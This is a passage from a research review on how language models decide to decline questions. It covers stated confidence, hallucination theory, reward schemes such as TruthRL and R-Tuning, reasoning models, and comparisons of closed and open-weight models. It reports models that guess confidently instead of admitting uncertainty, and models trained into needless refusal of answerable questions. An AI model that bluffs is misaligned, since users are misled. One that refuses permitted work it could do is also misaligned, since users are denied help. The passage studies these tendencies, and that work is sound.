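A better test measures stated confidence and refusals on the same questions, and records the model's answer even when the model withholds it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, ran such a test on two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, and five open-weight ones, including Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

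Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every question set. But the difference was only 3 to 26 percentage points, so many wrong answers still reached the user.

A model's stated confidence predicted which answers the model would withhold better than it predicted which answers were wrong. The gap in discrimination averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. Token probabilities, where available, predicted both about equally well. In models that did not reason before answering, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

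This gap could arise even if stated confidence is only an imperfect estimate of being right. If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will closely predict which answers it withholds. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted which answers the non-reasoning models would withhold (a median of 0.64), but no longer separated right answers from wrong ones (0.49). Stated confidence seems to partly reflect a model's readiness to stand by an answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

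The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of a model's evidence about its answer. This is less plausible for models that reason before answering, because much of their uncertainty may arise during the reasoning.

Gemma 4's internal activity supports the same interpretation. A probe on its activity just after it answered, before withholding was mentioned, predicted whether it would later withhold the answer, with a discrimination of 0.94. A similar probe predicted whether the answer was right with a discrimination of only 0.66. Kumaran isolated the part of the activity that varied with stated confidence but not with token probability. Pushing that part toward low confidence made the model withhold more answers.

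An earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues had a similar result. In GPT-4o and three open-weight models, stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than token probability did, but it still improved predictions of when the model would abstain. A low stated confidence and a refusal on the same question may therefore both reflect the same tendency to abstain, so they are not independent warnings.

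Some evidence suggests that the two abilities go together. Across 46 combinations in Kumaran's later study, stated confidence tended to predict refusals better where it also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a correlation of 0.51. But the combinations are not independent, because the same few models appear many times. The result also concerns discrimination, so it doesn't show that models with more accurate percentages make better refusals.

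The token probabilities of GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B (with its reasoning mode off) were about equally informative about errors, but only GPT-4o's refusals were closely related to those probabilities. On the SimpleQA questions, whether an answer was right explained 13 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's token probabilities and 14 per cent in Qwen's, after allowing for whether the model later withheld the answer. The decision to withhold explained a further 27 per cent in GPT-4o but only 2 per cent in Qwen. This suggests that models can differ in how they use equally good information, but one pair of models is too few to say whether closed models generally use it better.

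## How training and instructions set a model's willingness to decline

Differences in training may explain why GPT-4o's refusals followed its token probabilities much more closely than Qwen3-235B's did. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it is trained to predict text, and most of its answering habits in post-training. Instructions in the prompt can shift those habits without changing the model itself.

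### What text prediction leaves behind

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a plot from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report that compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Confidence matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, which rewards some replies over others, and less closely afterwards.

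A well-calibrated model can still make things up. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. It is perfectly calibrated, because each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But if it writes a date, that date has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

Kalai and the other authors, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove a more general version of this. They show that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain small probability. The test for the sorter is an equal mixture of valid statements and random, plausible errors. The proof then gives a lower limit on how often the model writes errors:

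error rate ≥ 2 × (sorter's error rate) − (valid replies ÷ possible errors) − δ

The second term is tiny for birthdays, where two replies are valid (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own text and the training text score above the sorter's cut-off. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if the two rates differed, the model could predict text better by raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cut-off.

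A system that sorts true statements from false ones must do badly on facts that follow no pattern and that the model has not seen, so a calibrated model must write errors about them. Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once indicates how much remains unseen.

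The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and the errors in real text would lead to more hallucination. The proof also applies only to models calibrated in this sense. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no independent notion of truth. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if the statement is true.

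### Why rewards for right answers teach guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for a refusal, but possibly less than for a passable answer that contains invented facts. Developers who tune models for such tests will favour ones that guess, and adding a few separate tests of hallucination won't change that.

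Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward can make refusals rarer but never more common. In GRPO, a common method, a model writes several replies to each question, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If one reply is right, any refusals score below the average and become less likely. If the group contains only refusals and wrong answers, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them.

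In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on four factual datasets without giving it documents to consult. The original model declined about 15 per cent of the questions. After training with a reward that scored answers only as right or wrong, it declined none.

Other stages of post-training can have the opposite effect. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage. Training on example replies, and then on people's preferences between replies, made the models better at abstaining on most kinds of unanswerable question, though performance on questions with missing context dropped sharply in the first stage. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then made the models worse at abstaining.

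Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing tests are graded. Each question would include a confidence target *t* and an instruction to answer only if confidence is above it. A wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a penalty chosen so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. When the target is explicit, one model can be the best at every target by answering whenever its chance of being right is above that target. If the target is hidden, the ranking depends on how cautious each model is.

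Stating the target may not be enough, since the models Wang and colleagues tested largely ignored stated penalties. The proposal therefore depends on developers training their models to respond to the targets, which the new grading is meant to encourage.

### GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA to illustrate the effect of grading. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

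| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

GPT-5-thinking-mini almost certainly did not decline at random. If o4-mini had declined 52 per cent of the questions at random, it would have correctly answered only about 12 of every 100 questions asked, whereas GPT-5-thinking-mini correctly answered 22.

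OpenAI's comparison doesn't show that GPT-5-thinking-mini is better than o4-mini at predicting which questions it will get right. o4-mini answered nearly everything, so its few refusals give almost no evidence of how well it can predict this. Its estimates may have been equally good but had little effect on whether it answered. GPT-5-thinking-mini's answers to the questions it declined, and o4-mini's confidence scores, would help to settle this, but OpenAI's table includes neither.

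The larger models differ much less. According to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects test results, GPT-5-thinking got 55 per cent of the questions right and 40 per cent wrong, so it declined only about 5 per cent. The older o3 got 54 per cent right and 46 per cent wrong.

### Teaching refusal by example

The earliest methods train a model on examples of when to decline. R-Tuning, from 2024, is the best known. A developer asks the model questions with known answers, replaces the known answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and trains the model on the result.

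Meta described a similar method for Llama 3 in 2024. Llama 3 wrote questions about passages from its training text, answered each one several times, and graded its answers against the passage. When its answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal, and Meta used these refusals in post-training.

The labels used in these methods reflect what one version of the model knows, but training on them changes the model. They also give the model no direct information about why it should answer one question and refuse another, so it may simply learn to refuse more.

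That seems to have happened when Wei, Yang and colleagues built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the label only if all 256 were wrong. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the factual questions in its training. The model declined 91 per cent of the problems, and its accuracy was 2.4 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the original model.

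### Rewarding refusals

Wei, Yang and colleagues propose TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning with three rewards: +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward is therefore the net score divided by 100. When none of the replies in a group is right, the refusals now score above the wrong answers and become more likely. The model's current replies determine the rewards, so no one has to label in advance which questions it can answer.

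The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four factual datasets. The model had no documents to consult and was trained on questions from only one of the four datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Example answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
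| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

After R-Tuning, the model declined three times as many questions as before, but the answers it gave were no more reliable. Its refusals were not random. Training on example answers alone reduced accuracy to 24.8 per cent, and declining 46.6 per cent of the questions at random would have reduced it to about 13 per cent. With R-Tuning, accuracy was 19.9 per cent. The method seems to have taught the model something about which questions to decline while making its answers worse.

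Compared with the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward, which answered everything, TruthRL gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it gave 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones. The drop in right answers only approximates the number of needless refusals, because each comparison is between two separately trained models. On the mathematics problems, TruthRL declined only 2.7 per cent and got 84.6 per cent right, so it did not show R-Tuning's blanket caution.

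Later methods adjust the reward for refusing. *REIN* (2026) samples several answers to each question during training, treats the question as within the model's knowledge if at least one answer is right, and penalises refusals on those questions. This should reduce needless refusals, but it also penalises a justified refusal if one of the sampled answers is right by luck.

### When a penalty silences the model

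Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, object to using such penalties as training rewards. They prove that a model trained this way may learn to refuse every question, including those it could answer, whereas an ideal decision-maker would answer only when its confidence was above the right threshold.

Training can teach a model to decline almost every question if the training questions are so hard that answering all of them would lose points overall. Wrong answers to the hard questions lower the model's willingness to answer any question, including easy ones. Once the model almost never answers, it has few chances to earn the points that would teach it to answer the easy questions again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but the penalty's corrective effect weakens at the same rate as those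 chances. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, so the training appears to be working.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tracked 500 questions it could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got 94 to 97 per cent right when forced to answer. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions and left everything else unchanged, the probability stayed at 1.000. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

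They also found that GRPO can cancel the intended penalty because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If a group contains one answer and the rest are refusals, the size of the penalty has no effect, and only whether the answer was right matters. A developer might set a penalty of nine points to get a threshold of 90 per cent, but the model would learn a threshold of 50 per cent once answers became rare.

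The experiments used one family of small models, chose training questions that met the conditions of the proof, and forced the models to choose between answering and refusing at the first token. TruthRL did not collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough to avoid the problem. Questions from hard factual tests would not be easy enough, because nearly all the models in the first AA-Omniscience results had negative net scores. Training on such questions with a one-point penalty would at first push these models toward refusing.

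This objection applies to using the penalty in training, not to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to use confidence targets in tests. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) also finds, in experiments with logic tasks, that whether reinforcement learning taught a model to bluff depended on the ratio of the payoffs and on how often the model succeeded before training.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach requires the model to answer every question and trains it to state an accurate confidence. The developer or user can then choose a threshold afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. If *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

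*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The first term rewards right answers, and the second subtracts the Brier score. Suppose a model answers 1845 to the question about the railway at Ely and has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If it states 100 per cent confidence, its average reward is 0.2. If it states 60 per cent, its average reward is 0.36, the highest it can get with that answer.

A model that states its true chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence. Some other scoring rules for confidence lack this property. A logarithmic score, for example, can make a surely wrong answer the better choice because its penalties have no limit.

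Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions accompanied by paragraphs of text, after removing the relevant information from some of the paragraphs. The table also shows the average over six other datasets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets | Discrimination, other datasets |
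|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised discrimination to 0.69 while barely reducing accuracy, and most of the gain carried over to other datasets. The improvement is more than a change of threshold, but it applies only to the model's stated confidence. The pretrained model also did badly on this measure, so RLCR may have taught the model to report information it already had.

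RLCR gives the model no option to refuse, so it cannot cause the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. They recommend a similar method that gives right answers more weight. With equal weights, the average reward is *p*², where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This hardly changes when *p* is close to zero, so training rewards the model little for improving on questions it almost never gets right. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

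### Comparing methods at the same answer rate

A training method can make answers more reliable by improving them or by withholding more of the wrong ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these effects in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* by comparing methods at the same answer rate. They trained three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of factual questions.

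For each method, the researchers counted how many questions the trained model answered. They then withheld the least certain answers from the original model, which had not been trained to abstain, until it answered the same number. They measured certainty by semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers to a question agree in meaning. For a third model, trained only to give correct answers, they used a probe on its internal activity to choose which answers to withhold.

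| Method | Errors among answers given | Original model, least certain answers withheld | Accuracy-trained model, least certain answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a 2026 method | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original model with a good filter. TruthRL did better than the filtered model because it gave better answers. For every hundred answers it gave, it corrected about five more mistakes by the original model than it introduced. Its refusals were no better chosen than the filter's. About 84 per cent of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, almost the same share as for the filter.

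TruthRL's refusals were still much better than those of a simple filter. When Zhang and colleagues withheld answers according to token probability, only 59 per cent of the withheld answers were wrong. A model trained with TruthRL decides whether to decline in a single reply, whereas semantic entropy requires several answers to each question. The training therefore seems to let a model use information that an outsider could otherwise get only by asking repeatedly.

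A filter is easier to adjust because changing one number makes it stricter or more lenient, whereas a trained model has a fixed answer rate. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for refusing, from −0.5 to +0.5, and in eight of nine cases the answer rate varied by less than five points. The same rewards had a larger effect when Wei, Yang and colleagues used them to train a model that could consult documents, producing abstention rates of 15, 24 and 34 per cent. How much the reward changes a model's willingness to answer seems to depend on the questions and the training.

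Training only for right answers sometimes damaged the model's confidence signals. Accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points in every case, but for Llama 3.1 8B, token probabilities and agreement among answers often became much worse at identifying errors. A new probe trained on the updated model worked about as well as before, so the information was still inside the model but was harder to read from its answers.

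### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reasoning models learn to write out steps before they answer, usually through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88 per cent of a sample that people had checked.

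Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less well on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and they did worse even on mathematics and science problems, which they had been trained to solve. Letting them reason at greater length raised their accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had no consistent effect. Model size made almost no difference, with similar results for Llama 3.1 models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

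The 24 per cent figure rests on only two pairs of models, but later work supports it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models in six pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including newer Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1 models. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering. All the models were open-weight, so the results may not hold for the closed models that lead the rankings in late 2026.

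Reasoning models often notice that a question can't be answered but answer it anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. In Li and Gu's tests (*AbstentionOPSD*, 2026), Qwen3-4B still gave an answer more than 40% of the time after noting in its reasoning that a necessary fact was missing.

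This suggests that reasoning training mainly makes models more willing to answer, while leaving them able to recognise a faulty question. If so, a modest change in the reward should help. When Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing, abstention improved by 14.7 per cent on average, and the reasoning became 44 per cent shorter.

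Most of these questions lack a premise or have no definite answer, so they don't test whether a model declines when it can't recall a fact. On SimpleQA, some reasoning models, such as o4-mini, hardly ever decline, while others, such as GPT-5-thinking-mini, decline often. Reasoning training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to decline factual questions it can't answer.

### What instructions can change

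A short instruction can make a model much better at declining questions with a missing premise. Li and Gu gave Qwen3-4B a two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information was sufficient and to abstain otherwise. Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions, most of which had a missing premise, rose from 47.0 to 74.8 per cent, while needless abstentions on answerable questions rose only from 0.0 to 0.6 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues used a longer prompt describing when to abstain, which also helped ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless abstentions.

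A model can make these gains without getting better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. If it can already separate most of them, lowering its threshold for declining is enough to catch many more faulty questions while rejecting few sound ones.

Li and Gu provide further evidence for this by training Qwen3-4B to respond without the instruction as it had with it. They used a single training problem, which asked for the cost of a payphone call but omitted the initial rate. After ten training steps, correct abstentions reached 86.1 per cent. Needless abstentions rose to 3.2 per cent, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6 to 87.1 per cent. Probes detected missing premises about as well before the training as after it, but the trained model was far less likely to answer when they detected one. When the researchers repeated the training with the initial rate included, abstention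 did not improve.

Cautious instructions are less effective when a question tests whether the model remembers a fact, because right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart. Pan and colleagues' instructions changed refusal rates on SimpleQA far more than they changed the Refusal Index. A model that becomes more cautious on such questions withholds right answers along with wrong ones.

A prompt can improve discrimination if it gives the model more evidence, such as the list of its own attempts that helped Kadavath and colleagues' model. An instruction to be careful adds no such evidence. A researcher can compare forced answers before and after a new prompt or training method to see whether it improved discrimination or only moved the threshold for declining. If only the threshold has moved, a more cautious model will decline additional questions in roughly the order of its old confidence,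 including some it would have answered correctly.

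## The first comparisons of closed and publicly available models

The claim that closed models judge their own knowledge better comes from a study by Ren and colleagues. They asked each model every question at least twice, once allowing it to reply "Unknown" and once requiring an answer. Readers can therefore use the published figures to check whether the closed models were better at telling what they knew from what they didn't, or simply knew more.

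They tested three closed models from OpenAI: Davinci003 (a late version of GPT-3), ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of two publicly available models, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral, from the French company of the same name. The results below come from the revised paper, which used January 2024 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced all five.

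Each model received 500 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). One prompt asked for a short answer. Another told the model to answer if it could and otherwise to reply "Unknown", which counted as giving up. A third showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false, again allowing "Unknown".

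An answer counted as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer, so some answers marked wrong were probably right but worded differently. The closed models also got a longer prompt for their answers, which encouraged them to infer a plausible answer from general knowledge. The different prompt could explain part of their lead in accuracy.

Ren and colleagues don't say which measure they based their conclusion about closed models on. It was most likely attempted accuracy, which was higher for every closed model than for either open-weight model on all three sets.

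But a model with more knowledge has higher attempted accuracy even if it is no better at choosing which questions to decline. GPT-4 got 35 per cent of Natural Questions right when it had to answer them all, so even if it had declined questions at random, its attempted accuracy would have been about twice Llama 2's 18 per cent.

### Right answers among the questions given up

A fairer test compares a model's accuracy on the questions it accepted with its accuracy on those it gave up. For most of these results, Ren and colleagues published only the accuracy on accepted questions, but the other figure can be calculated because overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two. GPT-4 answered 173 of the 500 Natural Questions correctly, including 166 of the 424 it accepted, so it must have got 7 of the other 76 right, or about 9 per cent. The next table gives the results for Natural Questions.

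| Model | Access | Right, all questions | Gave up | Right, accepted questions | Right, given-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 35% | 15% | 39% | 9% |
| ChatGPT | Closed | 33% | 57% | 43% | 26% |
| Davinci003 | Closed | 27% | 29% | 33% | 14% |
| Llama 2 | Open-weight | 17% | 7% | 18% | 3% |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 11% | 50% | 16% | 6% |

All five models were more accurate on the questions they accepted than on those they declined, so none declined at random. The gap was 30 percentage points for GPT-4, 16 for ChatGPT and 15 for Llama 2. ChatGPT declined far too often. It could have correctly answered 76 of the 287 questions it declined, compared with the 91 it accepted and got right.

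The size of the gap also depends on how much a model knows. Llama 2 got only 83 questions right in all. Even if it had accepted all of them, its gap would have been 18 points, compared with GPT-4's 30. Its actual gap was 15 points, close to that maximum.

Pan and colleagues designed their Refusal Index to reduce this dependence on accuracy and the number of refusals. The index can be estimated from Ren and colleagues' figures because they include a forced answer to every question. The table shows the gap in percentage points, followed by the approximate index.

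| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 (0.49) | 23 (0.31) | 26 (0.44) | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT | 16 (0.26) | 27 (0.40) | 14 (0.24) | 0.30 |
| Davinci003 | 19 (0.35) | 27 (0.31) | 16 (0.39) | 0.35 |
| Llama 2 | 15 (0.38) | 29 (0.34) | 5 (0.15) | 0.29 |
| Mistral | 10 (0.30) | 30 (0.48) | 14 (0.40) | 0.39 |

The closed models average 0.36, barely above the open-weight models' 0.34. GPT-4 has the highest average, but Mistral comes second, ahead of ChatGPT and Davinci003. On TriviaQA, both open-weight models have larger gaps than any closed model, even though they have much less factual knowledge.

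Many of these values depend on only a few questions. Llama 2 gave up on only 33 of the Natural Questions and would have got one of them right. If it had got three right, its index would have fallen from 0.38 to about 0.18. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 gave up on 24 questions and GPT-4 on 44, so their order could easily be due to chance. Ren and colleagues also report two different give-up rates for Mistral on Natural Questions, 49.8 and 69.8 per cent, although its index is about 0.3 with either.

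The claim holds only for GPT-4, which chose well on two of the three sets, and Llama 2, which chose badly on HotpotQA. Neither result supports a general difference between closed and open-weight models. The comparison also confounds access with size, since both open-weight models were small and Ren and colleagues suppose that the closed ones were larger.

### Judging answers already given

The models' judgements of their own answers support the claim even less. The table shows how often those judgements were right, and how many of its answers to Natural Questions each model judged correct.

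| Model | Judged correctly, Natural Questions | Judged correctly, TriviaQA | Judged correctly, HotpotQA | Answers called right, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 77% | 46% | 90% |
| ChatGPT | 43% | 72% | 43% | 84% |
| Davinci003 | 45% | 70% | 44% | 73% |
| Llama 2 | 47% | 58% | 55% | 58% |
| Mistral | 38% | 48% | 27% | 68% |

Llama 2 beat all three closed models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but lost to them on TriviaQA, where the closed models had answered most of the questions correctly.

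Accuracy distorts this measure too. If a model judges all its answers to be right, its judgements will be correct exactly as often as its answers are. GPT-4 scored 77 per cent on TriviaQA, but it could have scored 76 per cent by calling every answer right, because it answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly.

On the two harder sets, the measure gives higher scores to models that mark more of their answers as wrong. Llama 2 did this more often than the others, which may fully explain its lead. Every model would have scored better on those sets by marking all its answers as wrong. GPT-4 marked 90 per cent of its answers to Natural Questions as right, but only 35 per cent were.

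The percentages are not strictly comparable either. Many do not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 500, so Ren and colleagues must have left some questions out, presumably those where the model replied "Unknown".

### When documents supply the facts

Ren and colleagues repeated the test with ten Wikipedia passages attached to each question, which narrowed the differences in accuracy between models. On Natural Questions, accuracy had ranged from 11 to 35 per cent without passages, but it ranged from 33 to 44 per cent with passages chosen for being close in meaning to the question. This makes it easier to compare the models on the gap in accuracy between the questions each one accepted and those it gave up on.

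Llama 2 now had the smallest gap on all three sets. On Natural Questions its gap was 18 points, against 29 to 32 for the closed models. Mistral's 23-point gap was also smaller than theirs, but on TriviaQA its gap was larger than ChatGPT's, and on HotpotQA it was larger than GPT-4's and Davinci003's. These results are better evidence of a weakness in Llama 2 than the first test gave. However, a model given documents has to judge whether they contain the answer as well as whether it can recall one.

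Irrelevant passages made GPT-4 give up on far more questions but barely changed how many it could answer correctly. When the researchers attached ten passages picked at random from Wikipedia, it got 34.4 per cent of Natural Questions right, compared with 34.6 per cent without any passages. The share of questions it gave up on rose from 15.2 to 71.4 per cent.

### Invented things and false premises

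Other early comparisons used questions that no model should answer. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnknownBench, a test with three kinds of unanswerable question. Some asked about invented things, such as the capital of "Eprurg". Some rested on a false premise, such as why human blood is colourless. The rest were real Google searches with one noun replaced by an invented word. The test had about 6,600 of these questions and a similar number of ordinary ones for comparison.

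A reply counted as a refusal if it contained words typical of an apology, a denial or an abstention. This criterion is crude, but Liu and colleagues found that it agreed closely with human judgement. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the unaltered Google searches.

| Model | Access | Refused, unanswerable | Refused, answerable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 65.1% | 12.1% | 53.7% |
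| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 53.8% | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 51.7% | 8.7% | 48.3% |
| Claude 2 | Closed | 43.1% | 8.1% | 37.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | Open-weight | 32.9% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Chat-Bison, from Google | Closed | 27.5% | 11.1% | 38.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | Open-weight | 25.1% | 9.4% | 45.6% |

Liu and colleagues contrast GPT-4's 65.1 per cent with an average of 28.3 per cent for the chat models of three open-weight families, Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. But 28.3 per cent matches the average for the five Llama 2 and Vicuna models alone. Including Mistral 7B raises the average to about 33 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the four closed models.

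The closed models were ahead on average, but the two groups overlapped. Mistral 7B refused more of the unanswerable questions than three of the four closed models. It also refused more of the answerable ones, so some of its lead came from refusing more often in general. But the difference between its two refusal rates was about 36 percentage points, slightly more than Claude 2's 35 and far more than Chat-Bison's 16.

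Post-training explains these results much better than knowledge or size does. Mistral 7B refused 7.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions before post-training and 53.8 per cent after it. Llama 2 70B answered more of the ordinary questions correctly than Claude 2 but refused far fewer of the unanswerable ones. It also refused no more of them than Llama 2 7B.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings of closed models such as Claude 2 followed accuracy more closely than those of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Claude 2 was right on 32 per cent of the ordinary questions it rated 7, 42 per cent of those it rated 8, and 52 per cent of those it rated 9. They call this relatively well calibrated. Accuracy did rise with the rating, which is a sign of discrimination, but answers rated 8 out of 10 were right less than half the time.

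Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with twelve open models and called the two closed ones clear winners. Six of the nine tasks required an answer, and the other three required a refusal:

- Describing a famous meeting between two people who were never alive at the same time, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. A proper refusal denied that they had met.
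- Listing more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v". The model had to list nothing, and the prompt offered "no response" as a way out.
- Finding scientific references for a false claim, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus. The model had to give none.

The table shows how often selected models refused.

| Model | Access | Impossible meetings | Impossible lists | References for false claims | Average |
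|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 100% | 61% | 52% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 96% | 62% | 33% | 64% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 100% | 45% | 27% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | Open-weight | 100% | 50% | 18% | 56% |
| Alpaca 7B | Open-weight | 13% | 30% | 97% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 32% | 67% | 24% | 41% |

GPT-4's lead depends heavily on the references. Without them, its average lead over the small Llama 2 model shrinks from 15 points to about 5. Three Llama models (two of them in the table) matched GPT-4 on impossible meetings, and Mistral 7B beat it on impossible lists. GPT-4's lead was also narrow on the tasks that required an answer, where both closed models scored 0.70 and the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.68.

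Alpaca refused 97 per cent of the time on the references task, yet it described most of the impossible meetings as if they had happened. On a programming task, it invented no software packages but seldom wrote a useful program. A weak model can score well on a test that rewards producing nothing because it fails to carry out the instruction. UnknownBench guards against this by including matched answerable questions, which Ravichander and colleagues' refusal tasks lack.

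These tests also measure whether a model disputes a question, which the survey by Wen and colleagues lists as a separate kind of abstention from declining for lack of knowledge. A model has to know roughly when Nietzsche and Watt lived to deny that they met. A model that knows more can therefore refuse more often without being any better at recognising what it doesn't know.

### Choosing "I don't know" from a list

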